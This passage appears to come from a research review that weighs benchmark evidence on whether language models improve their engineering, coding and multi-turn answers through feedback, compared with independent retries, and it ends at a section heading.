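*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks from nine fields, including control, robotics, structures, operating systems and analog chips. Each task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, so all of them can be solved. As in van Dijk and Vrkic's benchmark, software tests the model's design, usually by simulation, and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 with partial credit, and a log.

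With one attempt per task, averaged over three trials, OpenAI's o3 passed 34.4 percent of tasks, the highest rate among the twelve models and settings tested. GPT-4o passed 15.7 percent. No model passed any of the five analog chip tasks.

Guo and colleagues then had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini) revise their designs for 71 of the tasks. Each new prompt repeated the task and added the model's earlier designs with their scores, measurements and logs. Pass rates rose with more iterations, and o3 reached almost 60 percent after ten. Pass rates on this subset were slightly lower than on the full benchmark, so o3 gained at least about 25 percentage points.

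Extra attempts alone would have produced part of this gain. Of the tasks that o3 solved at least once in three independent trials, it solved 61 percent in all three. Given its pass rate, this means o3 solved between about 40 and 46 percent of the full benchmark at least once in three trials. It would have solved more tasks in ten trials, but the experiment does not show how many more.

The five analog chip tasks remained unsolved after ten iterations, but so few tasks are weak evidence about chip design in general. The trained model in *SLIC* learned to adjust amplifier circuits using a simulator's reports, which suggests that such reports can help a model trained to use them. Guo and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers from three models. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints made up roughly 55 to 67 percent of the errors, and wrong arithmetic at most 9 percent.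 Measurements probably help a model more with a violated constraint than with missing knowledge, but this classification can't confirm that because it covers only single attempts.

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) uses rocket design, where a continuous score tracks progress from turn to turn. The model chooses a motor, materials, a launch angle and the dimensions of the body, fins and parachutes, and a simulator computes the flight. In the altitude task, the rocket should peak at 3,048 meters. Half of the score depends on how close it gets, and the rest on cost, drift, landing speed and whether the rocket stays intact. In the landing task, the rocket should land at a point about 5.7 kilometers away, and its distance from that point determines three quarters of the score.

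During revision, the prompt includes every earlier design, the model's reasoning and the simulated results. One person with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions did the same tasks with the same tools and had ten attempts. The table gives scores out of 100. It shows a range where Simonds describes the level at which a model settled or varied but doesn't give an exact peak.

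| Designer | Altitude, single design | Altitude, best of ten separate designs | Altitude, revision | Landing, single design | Landing, best of ten separate designs | Landing, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 28.5 | 56.6 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.6 | 68.3 | 68–69 | 31.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.4 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 40–45 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 56.5 | 43–57 | 15.3 | not given | at most 23 |
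| Human | 44.3 | | 76.6 | 46 | | 91.6 |

Three of the four models made better first designs for the altitude task than the human did, but the human overtook them within five attempts. Simonds then gave Claude 3.7 and o1 thirty iterations. Claude leveled off at 75.7 and o1 at 67.7, both below the human's best score.

Claude's plateau on the altitude task was within about four points of 80.0, the highest score that any method reached. The limit was more serious on the landing task, where o1 scored about 20 points below the human and GPT-4o made almost no progress. GPT-4o never scored above 23, and under Simonds's stated weights, a cheap rocket that stays intact and lands gently can earn up to 25 points without getting any closer to the target.

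Simonds claims that revision always reached higher peaks and concludes that the models learn from feedback. This conclusion is plausible for Claude on both tasks and for o1 on the landing task. For o1 on the altitude task, ten separate designs did about as well as revision. DeepSeek's best separate landing design beat the level at which its revisions settled, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about peaks. The revision curves also show the best of three runs, so the best result came from up to thirty designs under revision and only ten without it.

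A much smaller model did better after training. Simonds trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights using reinforcement learning, in which the simulator's scores determine how the weights change. It scored 80.0 on the altitude task and 95.6 on the landing task, where its best rocket landed 12 meters from the target. So better designs existed, and a language model could write them in the required format. But the training took about 3,000 simulations to pass the human's scores, whereas a revision run uses ten to thirty, and it changed the weights. Like those of van Dijk and Vrkic's trained model, these results are not evidence of latent ability in the model before training.

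All the untrained models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their plateaus are a poor guide to the limits of current models. The newer models that van Dijk and Vrkic tested also gained from revision, but they solved fewer than half of the alloy and quantum tasks after twenty turns. The first premise holds across a fair range of engineering and scientific design, though the amount that feedback helps varies greatly, and on some tasks it doesn't help at all.

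### When requirements arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction is a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before he is ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message. The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, with ten conversations for each model on each instruction.

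On average, the models scored 39 percent lower than when they received the complete instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 97 to 68 percent on programming and from 97 to 44 percent on database queries. To check whether the rewording had made the tasks harder, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message. The models then kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages.

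The models did worse even though they could propose a solution after every message and succeeded as soon as one was correct. After a wrong answer, the user supplied the next piece of information without commenting on the mistake. More turns and attempts are evidently not enough to improve results when nothing in the conversation identifies the error.

Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best conversations with its worst, using the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores. The 90th percentile fell by 16 percent on average, but the gap between the two more than doubled. So the models could often still reach a good answer, but much less consistently. Setting the sampling temperature to zero did little to help.

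Laban and colleagues attribute the problem partly to premature answers. The models guess at missing details, propose a full solution and then rely too much on it when the real details arrive. A further test with GPT-4o supports this. On four of the tasks, it averaged 59.1 when the pieces arrived separately and 76.6 when the user then restated all of them in a final message. It averaged 90.9 when it received the same pieces together at the start. In the last two cases, GPT-4o had all the information before its last answer, so the earlier conversation apparently lowered its average by about 14 points.

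This may matter for revision too, because a revision loop also fills the context with wrong answers. In the design tasks, the benefit of the measurements that accompany those answers seems to outweigh any harm. A model might do even better if the harness removed some of the failed designs and kept only the lessons from them, but none of these experiments tested this.

A conversation could also make answers worse even when the request is complete. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models the same self-contained question both alone and at the end of a conversation on related topics. To keep the conversation the same for every model, they had another model write the earlier replies. A third model then judged which of the tested model's two answers was better. For nine of ten models, the judge more often chose the answer given alone. The answer given in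 the conversation won 40.2 percent of the comparisons for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2.

These numbers measure preference, so an answer that lost wasn't necessarily wrong. They also aren't corrected for length, and language-model judges often favor longer answers. Graf and colleagues corrected for length when they compared each model with a fixed reference model, and the conversation made less difference in those comparisons. GPT-5.2 won 82.1 percent of them in a conversation and 83.5 percent without one, and win rates fell by more than two points for only three of the ten models. Together with the results of Laban and colleagues, this suggests that a conversation hurts performance most when the model has to assemble the task from several messages. The models also seem to lack practice with conversations. After fine-tuning on 10,000 synthetic conversations, a small Olmo 3 model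 won 42.9 percent of comparisons against its own single-turn answers, up from 30.1 percent.

### When the model must build on its own work

In programming, an early mistake can remain in the files and affect everything built on them. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands, on 26 projects. Each project has 5 to 15 rounds, for a total of 227. In each round the user asks for something new or revises an earlier request, and the tests cover all requirements still in force. The agent keeps its files and conversation between rounds.

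Shen and colleagues compare two scores. For the single-round score, the agent starts each round from a correct reference solution to all earlier rounds. For the multi-round score, it continues from its own files, and the run ends at the first failed round, with no credit for later rounds. The agent has four runs per project, and a round counts as passed if any run passes it.

Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds than on multi-round projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score, 78.9, but only the third-best multi-round score, 44.0. Opus 4.7 had the best multi-round score, 54.0, compared with 76.7 on single rounds. Anyone relying on single-round scores would overestimate how well an agent would manage a whole project.

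Shen and colleagues conclude that the agents' own accumulated work causes much of the drop. But the scoring rule would produce a large drop even if that work did no harm. Suppose an agent has a 75 percent chance of passing each round, whatever state its files are in, and a project has nine rounds. A single run that stops at the first failure earns credit for 31 percent of the rounds on average. With four independent runs and the best result counted for each round, the average rises to 65 percent. Runs on the same project tend to fail at the same places, so a realistic average lies between the two, and Opus 4.7's score of 54.0 is in that range.

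Shen and colleagues also found that agents could solve 57 percent of the failed rounds when they started from the reference solution. This is weak evidence of damage from earlier work if the count includes rounds that an agent never reached because its run had already ended. In that case, the figure largely repeats the single-round score, which is between 52 and 57 percent in rounds 3 to 8. Shen and colleagues did identify cases in which new edits broke features that had worked before, but in 87 to 90 percent of the failures they examined, the main problem was a current requirement that the agent had not met.

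*EvoWeb* (2026) tested 14 coding models on extending 32 web applications over 320 successive requests. Making features from different requests work together was consistently harder for the models than adding new features.

Neither benchmark is evidence against the first premise. In EvoCode-Bench, an agent that fails a round gets no report and no second try. Shen and colleagues note that recovering from failure is a separate ability, which they chose not to measure. An agent could get a low multi-round score and still fix most of its errors if someone showed it the failed tests.

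### Bug reports from a user who responds

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with an unfolding conversation. A simulated user reports a software bug, sometimes vaguely and sometimes with a wrong guess about the cause. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests run after every turn. If any still fail, the user's next message usually describes the most serious remaining problem in the words of someone using the software. So the agent receives feedback on its attempt and new information about the task in the same message. Of the 72 tasks, 50 contain one bug and allow up to five turns, while 22 contain a second bug that comes up later and allow up to eight.

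All 11 agents improved greatly, solving on average 18 percent of the tasks within one turn and 72 percent by the end. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the leading agents had solved after a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
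| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 |

Not all of this is a gain from feedback. An agent needs more than one turn to finish the tasks with a second bug, and many opening messages omit details that a normal benchmark would include. Wu and colleagues also gave these four agents 42 other tasks with complete bug reports and a single turn. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6 percent, slightly more than its final score in the table. The other three solved between 59.5 and 64.3 percent, which is 16 to 21 points below their final scores but 39 to 49 points above their scores after one turn. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that missing information explains much of the weak start.

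How the user communicates also affects the results. On the 50 tasks with one bug, Wu and colleagues tried a user who always describes the problem clearly and suggests the right cause. Three of the four agents did better, especially GPT-6-Astra, whose score rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for faster solutions. The fourth, Kimi-K3, did slightly worse.

The order of the four leading agents changes with the number of turns. Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Claude Opus 5 leads at most of the intermediate limits, and GPT-6-Astra goes from last of the four to first. But GPT-6-Astra finishes only one task out of 72 ahead of Opus 5 and Grok-4.6. Wu and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference in only five of the 55 pairs among the 11 agents after one turn, and in five at the end. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, which count as failures.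 The final ranking is therefore close to a tie, and the size of the gains is better evidence. GPT-6-Astra went from 9 solved tasks to 59, and Fable from 23 to 55. Van Dijk and Vrkic, and Yen and colleagues with Seq@K, also found that rankings changed when models received feedback, so a single-turn ranking isn't a reliable way to find the best model for interactive work.

### Which tasks gain from feedback

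Three features of a task might explain why feedback helps so much more on some tasks than on others: the oracle can measure the error, the result changes smoothly as the answer changes, and the first attempt nearly works. None of these studies varied one feature while holding the rest of the task constant, so what follows is inferred from comparisons between tasks that also differ in other ways.

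Models improved on the design tasks, where they received measurements, but often failed to recover when the instructions were split and they received no verdict. This suggests that a measurable error helps, but the models given split instructions were also missing part of the task, which may explain some of the difference. A measurable error is not sufficient, because the models that failed the analog chip tasks received scores, measurements and logs. An exact number may not be necessary, since the agents in UserSWE improved after receiving ordinary complaints, although these also contained new information.

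Smoothness probably helps a model that makes small adjustments. If small changes to an answer cause small changes in its score, the model can keep moving in whichever direction helps. Simonds observed that small changes to a rocket sometimes had disproportionately large effects on its flight, and scores on the landing task varied a great deal between runs. That may be one reason why the models stopped well short of the human on that task, although the human improved quickly with the same simulator. Some tasks also gain a great deal without smoothness. In van Dijk and Vrkic's benchmark, the largest gain was in choosing which genes to remove from a bacterium, a task with no intermediate options between one gene and another.

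The third feature fits the rocket results. On the altitude task, Claude 3.7's first designs were fairly good and its revisions came close to the best known score, while on the landing task every model started low and finished far below the human. The landing task is also more complicated, which could explain both the poor start and the poor finish. The share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt doesn't show how close its failed designs came, because a near miss and a hopeless design both count as failures. The single-shot score was zero on the analog chip tasks and about 2 percent on the controller tasks, yet feedback helped only with the controllers. An evaluator could use EngDesign's partial scores to test the third feature directly, by grouping the failed first designs by score and comparing how many in each group pass by the tenth iteration.

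## Feedback compared with the same number of independent attempts

A model with twenty turns has twenty chances to be right, so some of its gain might have come without feedback, which would contradict the second premise. Van Dijk and Vrkic didn't test independent attempts at a matched budget, but their single-shot scores limit what such attempts could have achieved.

### A limit on what retries can add

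If $p_i$ is again the probability that one attempt solves task $i$, pass@$k$ is the average over all tasks of

$$f(p_i) = 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{with} \qquad f''(p) = -k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2} \le 0.$$

The second derivative is never positive, so $f$ is concave, which means that each further increase in $p$ adds less than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over several values is at most the function of their average. A concave function also never falls below the straight line between its end points. Here the line runs from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$, so $f(p) \ge p$. If $\bar p$ is the single-shot score, it follows that

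$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k .$$

Retries raise the score most if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and add nothing if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. A model with a single-shot score of 10 percent could therefore solve anywhere from 10 to 88 percent of the tasks when given twenty independent attempts at each.

For the benchmark of van Dijk and Vrkic, we can pool the seven models and treat each of the 140 model-task pairs in a domain as a separate task. Each pair had three single-shot attempts, which makes 420 per domain. The number that succeeded was 8 in Controls and 72 in SSA. The table compares the upper limits with the scores under feedback, in percent, for these two domains and two others.

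| Domain | Single-shot | Five independent attempts, at most | Five turns with feedback | Twenty independent attempts, at most | Twenty turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 1.9 | 9 | 18.3 | 32 | 35.7 |
| SSA | 17.1 | 61 | 31.0 | 98 | 54.3 |
| FBA | 6.4 | 28 | 82.1 | 74 | 93.6 |
| Heat Exchanger | 22.6 | 72 | 92.6 | 99 | 97.1 |

In Controls, the feedback loop exceeds the limit at both lengths, though only by about 4 points after twenty turns. In SSA it stays far below the limit, so retries alone could account for the whole gain. The evidence that retries alone don't explain the gain is clearest in FBA, where models choose genes to remove from a bacterium. Five turns with feedback solved nearly three times as many tasks there as five independent attempts could have.

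The Controls limit is based on only 8 successes in 420 attempts, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro had five, Opus 4.6 had two and Sonnet 4.5 had one. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would be 0.8 to 3.7 percent. At 3.7 percent, the limit for twenty attempts rises to 53 percent, well above the reported 20-turn score of 35.7 percent. The limit for five attempts rises to 17 percent, still slightly below the reported 5-turn score of 18.3 percent. The 5-turn scores are therefore better evidence for feedback than the 20-turn scores.

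Results for single models are weaker still. GPT-5.2's rise in Controls, from no success in 60 answers to 45 percent, could have occurred even if feedback didn't help. A model with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and about a one in six chance of failing sixty times in a row.

However, retries would reach these limits only if all the tasks were equally hard, and they were not. If van Dijk and Vrkic calculated their standard errors from the 20 task averages, those errors give some idea of how the successes were distributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's standard error of 6 points fits only if its five successes fell on two tasks, and Opus 4.6's standard error of 3 points fits only if both of its successes fell on the same task. So the eight successes came from four of the 140 combinations. If the tasks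 had been equally hard, they would almost always have come from seven or eight.

This allows a tighter estimate, which counts the three combinations with two or three successes as solved. The other 137 produced one success in 411 attempts. If they all had that success rate, twenty attempts would solve about 5 percent of them, bringing the total to about 7 percent of all combinations. With the highest rate compatible with the data, the total would be about 25 percent after twenty attempts. After five, it would be about 9 percent, half of the 5-turn score. The 20-turn score is uncertain, but extra attempts are unlikely to explain the gain in Controls.

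The SSA successes are clustered too, and not only for Sonnet 4.5. For six of the seven models, the standard error is about as large as it can be for that number of successes, which means that repeated attempts mostly solved the same few tasks. Twenty independent attempts would therefore probably solve far fewer than 98 percent. It is hard to tell how many fewer from three attempts per task, because a model with a 4 percent chance of solving a task will usually fail three times in a row but has a 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. Drawing twenty independent answers for each of the 20 SSA tasks would show how many fewer, and would require 400 answers per model.

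### Direct comparisons of retries and revision

Early experiments often favored independent attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models explain and repair their own failed programs. When repairs counted toward the sampling budget, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the error. Grubisic and colleagues (2024), in *Compiler Generated Feedback for Large Language Models*, trained a model to choose settings that make compiled programs smaller. Telling the model about its errors and letting it try again improved results slightly, but sampling ten or more independent answers improved them much more.

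Yen and colleagues made the comparison with 16 newer models on seven sets of tasks. In their main comparisons, each model had five attempts, either independent or with feedback after each failure. For programming, they tested four models on 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro, two benchmarks in which the model must write one function and then use it in a harder one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs. "Bare verdict" means the model was told only that its code had failed the hidden tests, and "failed tests" means it also saw up to two of the tests it failed.

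| Model | MBPP Pro, independent | MBPP Pro, bare verdict | MBPP Pro, failed tests | HumanEval Pro, independent | HumanEval Pro, bare verdict | HumanEval Pro, failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

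Every model scored 13 to 64 points higher when shown the failed tests than with independent attempts. Since both methods had five attempts, the number of attempts can't explain the difference. But the failed tests also show expected outputs, so the gain doesn't measure only the model's ability to correct itself.

The bare verdict is a stricter test because it contains nothing about the error. Sonnet 4.6 still scored 17 to 26 points higher with it than with independent attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash 8 to 10 points higher. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out why its code failed. That is plausible, although rereading a failed program also gives the model more to reason about than starting over does. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash did almost no better with the verdict than with independent attempts.

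The other five sets of tasks have less exact oracles, because language models grade the answers against lists of criteria. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Two sets come from CLBench, one requiring the model to reason with specialist knowledge (DKR) and the other to apply a system of rules (RSA). HealthBench covers medical questions, and ResearchRubrics covers research reports. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the models tested on each set.

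| Tasks | Models | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 7 | 48 | 68 | 98 |
| CLBench DKR | 7 | 0.2 | 6 | 37 |
| CLBench RSA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| HealthBench | 6 | 3 | 4 | 63 |
| ResearchRubrics | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Independent attempts helped substantially only on AdvancedIF. On HealthBench they added about one point, while feedback raised the average from near zero to 63 percent. The feedback scores are somewhat inflated, because Yen and colleagues used the same tasks to choose the kind of informative feedback that worked best for each model. There were also only 10 RSA tasks. But neither weakness could explain differences of 30 to 60 points.

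Yen and colleagues then asked whether the models that gain most from retries also gain most from feedback. Across the 26 combinations of model and task set in this table, success within five independent attempts and success within five attempts with feedback had a rank correlation of 0.68. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values and ranges from −1 to 1. When they subtracted the first-attempt success rate from both to compare only the gains, the correlation was −0.08. They conclude that using feedback is a separate ability from producing a right answer by repeated sampling.

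This correlation is weaker evidence than the tables. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, and 11 of the 26 combinations had no gain from independent attempts, which leaves little variation to correlate. The calculation also mixes easy and hard task sets. On AdvancedIF, the feedback scores are so close to 100 percent that a model's gain mostly reflects how low it started. On HealthBench, no model gained more than about 3 points from independent attempts, but every model gained at least 50 from feedback. We would expect a low correlation from such data even if, within each task set, the models that gained more from independent attempts also tended to gain more from feedback.

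### Which kinds of feedback beat retries

In the DKR tasks, Yen and colleagues measured progress on individual criteria as well as complete solutions. They found the later answer that met the most criteria overall and calculated the share of the first answer's failed criteria that it met, which they call "criterion repair". Five models attempted 30 tasks under four conditions.

| What the model receives | Failed criteria repaired |
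|---|---|
| Nothing, because each attempt is independent | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

In the first row, more than a third of the failed criteria were "repaired" by answers written with no knowledge of the failure, because answers vary and the calculation uses the best one. An evaluator who looked only at the second or third row might credit the feedback with an improvement that independent attempts produce just as well. The difference between the bare verdict and independent attempts is −2.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −11.5 to 5.8, so a small benefit or harm is possible.

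A critic who had the criteria doubled the repair rate. The comparison is imperfect because, for two of the five models, the informed critic gave direct instructions while the uninformed one only asked questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions, and the repair rates still rose from 31–44 percent to 70–75 percent. Knowing the criteria therefore seems to matter more than having a critic. For the second premise, the relevant result is that a loop without outside information about the errors did no better than retries on these tasks. How much of the answer the informed critic's comments give away is a question for the third premise.

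The programming results show that how much a bare verdict helps depends on the task and the model. A bare verdict was useful to Sonnet 4.6 in programming, but across six models on DKR it raised the rate of complete solutions by only one point on average. A failing program often contains a mistake that a careful reader can find, whereas a DKR answer may fail because it omits something the graders wanted, and rereading the answer doesn't reveal what that was.

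### How revision goes wrong

Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48 percent of its revisions on the programming tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6 percent. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A wrong program resubmitted to fixed tests fails again, whereas an independent attempt might pass. This may be why Qwen gained so little from revision.

Other revisions change the answer without addressing the problem. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback says the model should have declined. GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash declined in its third attempt and passed in its fourth.

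Yen and colleagues estimated how common this is by having Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. It labeled 22 percent as addressing none of the feedback, 34 percent as addressing some and 44 percent as addressing all. A second Claude model labeled a sample, and its labels matched the first model's in 80 percent of cases. The percentages are approximate because no person checked the labels and some of the tested models were also Claude models.

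A revision that addresses all the feedback can still fail, because meeting one criterion can break another. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems, and its answer had to meet 18 requirements. Its first four answers failed four, three, two and one of them. The fifth corrected the remaining fault, a damaging generalization about a group. But it also proposed rewrites for material that should have gone to someone else for a decision, so it failed a requirement that the previous two answers had met. Yen and colleagues found this problem mainly in DKR and AdvancedIF, where an answer must meet many criteria at once. The controller tasks have a similar difficulty, since a gain that shortens the settling time may increase the overshoot.

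Yen and colleagues compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the harness kept the earlier attempts or replaced them with a summary, which might stop wrong answers in the context from misleading the model. Summaries changed success by less than 2 points in programming and AdvancedIF, but lowered it by 6 points on DKR, 7 on ResearchRubrics and 14 on HealthBench. The full text of failed answers evidently contains details that these models need. A better summary might preserve them, so the result doesn't rule out all forms of editing.

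### Equal attempts and equal cost

Each later turn in a loop costs more because the model processes its earlier answers again, but the loop ends as soon as it succeeds. Yen and colleagues calculated the cost of loops and independent attempts from model usage charges, stopping each run at its first success. A loop of up to three attempts cost 6 percent less than up to five independent attempts on MBPP Pro, and 21 percent less on HumanEval Pro. On DKR, none of six models solved more than about 14 percent of tasks with five independent attempts, while Opus 4.7 solved half with feedback.

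These calculations leave out some of the computation. The programming figures exclude running the tests, which usually takes little computation. The DKR figures exclude the critic, a large language model that reads each failed answer and comments on it. If the critic's tokens were counted, a fair comparison would have to allow more independent attempts. The first five attempts achieved so little on DKR that a few more would probably not close the gap, but the published comparison doesn't establish this. Where each oracle call is a slow simulation, as in some engineering work, it would make more sense to match the number of calls, which would again make five turns equal to five attempts.

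Whether models are tested with feedback or with independent attempts also affects which one looks best. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries four models on ten programming tasks and then uses the best one, with feedback, on new tasks. On HumanEval Pro, choosing by success within five independent attempts picked models that solved 71 percent of the new tasks on average. Choosing by success within three attempts with feedback raised this to 97 percent, and the trial cost less. The best and worst models were 11 points apart with independent attempts and 52 points apart with feedback. On AdvancedIF, feedback instead narrowed the gap from 33 points to 7.

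### Searches with and without a memory

Yen and colleagues compared feedback with independent attempts over only five attempts, compared with twenty turns in the controller and gene-circuit experiment. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared longer runs in which the model either could see its earlier solutions and their results or produced each solution without seeing them. The benchmark includes 20 machine-learning tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle and 10 classic problems, such as finding a short route through a set of points.

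After 20 steps, GPT-4o did better with its history than without it on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks. The other nine commercial or very large models did better with history on 11 to 15 tasks. If history made no difference, a model would do better with it on about ten tasks by chance, and on at least 14 about 6 percent of the time, so most of these results are inconclusive on their own. But all ten models did better with history on more than half of the tasks, which suggests a real, moderate benefit.

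The smallest models did worse with a history, and the disadvantage grew with longer runs. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights won 9 of the 20 tasks at 5 steps, 7 at 10 steps and 6 at 20 steps, and the version with 3 billion weights had almost the same results. On these tasks, both models would have done better with the same budget by starting over each time. A test with a weak model can therefore understate what feedback does for a stronger one, which may partly explain why the early studies favored sampling.

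On the 10 classic problems, history helped much less, and GPT-4o won only four and lost six. Li and colleagues suggest that a message such as "invalid cycle" marks the route as wrong without indicating how to improve it. The gene-removal tasks support part of this explanation. They also involve discrete choices, but the simulator returned measured values for each target, and feedback helped a great deal.

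### One long search or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed budget can run several short feedback loops and keep the best result, instead of running a single loop or making fully independent attempts. The best loop length may depend on the model. On DKR, Gemini 3 Flash made 20 of its 23 points of improvement in its first revision, while Opus 4.7 went from 0 to 17, 27, 47 and finally 50 percent. Restarting after the second attempt might have suited Gemini, but Opus would have missed most of its gain.

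*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with engineering problems that have no perfect answer, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it. The model starts from a working solution and tries to improve its score. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, had 256 steps for each of ten tasks. The steps could be split into one search of 256, two of 128, and so on down to sixteen of 16, and only the best result counted. The search program, OpenEvolve, selects which earlier solutions to include in each prompt.

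| Searches | Steps in each | Average score, relative to the best result on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than the number of searches, since restarting discards what the model has accumulated. The scores support this for the shortest searches, but one to eight searches differ by only 3 points, on ten tasks and with one model. Diminishing returns within each search may explain this. In their 500-step runs on all 47 tasks of the benchmark, the rate of improvements fell roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, and each improvement tended to be smaller than the last. If that pattern holds, the first 16 steps of a 256-step search contain about 55 percent of its improvements, including most of the large ones. A short search can then achieve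 much of what a long one does, and running sixteen of them gives more chances of a lucky start.

All of these searches used feedback, so the experiment shows how much discarding the history at intervals hurts performance. It doesn't show how well the model would have done with no history at all. To show that, Chi and colleagues would have needed one more row for the best of 256 independent solutions, scored in the same way.

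## How much reasoning and tool use the single attempt was allowed

The improvement under feedback could have another explanation besides extra attempts. The single attempt may have scored low because the test gave the model little chance to work on the problem before answering. Van Dijk and Vrkic told every model to respond with only a JSON object, limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and mention no code interpreter or other tool. An engineer who had to name three controller gains on the spot, without pencil and paper, would probably do badly too. If she improved after seeing some simulated responses, part of the improvement would only make up for not having been able to work the problem out first.

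### Three meanings of "single-shot"

At least three quite different procedures count as one submission without feedback:

- In an *immediate answer*, the model writes its answer with no reasoning before it.
- In a *reasoned answer*, the model first writes out its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens and which the user may never see. Anthropic describes this stage in its Claude models as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning what doesn't work.
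- In a *tool-assisted answer*, the model works privately with tools such as a code interpreter and submits once at the end.

The controller example shows how much these can differ. When overshoot is the only target, reasoning is enough, because the damping formula gives the gain directly. Suppose the same motor, with $y'' + 2y' = u$, must overshoot by 10 percent and also settle within 2 seconds. A model that reasons can work out that a derivative gain of $K_d = 2$ makes the oscillation die away as $e^{-2t}$, which is fast enough. The standard formula gives an overshoot of $e^{-2\pi/\omega}$, where $\omega = \sqrt{K-4}$ and $K$ is the proportional gain. Setting this to 0.1 gives $K \approx 11.45$.

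This answer fails. The derivative term also reacts to the sudden change in the desired position and gives the motor an extra push at the start, which the standard formula leaves out. The exact response is

$$y(t) = 1 - e^{-2t}\cos \omega t,$$

and with $K = 11.45$ it overshoots by 12.8 percent. That is a relative error of 28 percent, when a task with two targets allows 25. A more careful derivation would have caught the mistake. But a model with a code interpreter doesn't need to know about the extra push. It can compute the step response in a few lines of code, see 12.8 percent, lower $K$ to 9.8, and see an overshoot of 10.1 percent and a settling time of about 1.7 seconds. Then it submits, and the evaluator records a single-shot success.

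The tool-assisted answer contains a feedback loop. The model proposed a design, measured it and revised it, as it would in a 20-turn run, except that it ran the simulation itself.

A model can predict a result in its written reasoning, but the prediction may be wrong. Van Dijk and Vrkic print some reasoning from the small model they trained to design molecules that bind to proteins. In four of these examples, the model predicted a binding energy of −12.00 kilocalories per mole, and the simulator then computed values from −9.10 to −11.47. The designs still passed because the tasks only required the energy to be below a certain value. An error of that size would matter more if the energy had to match a target.

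### Whether the models could reason in the original experiment

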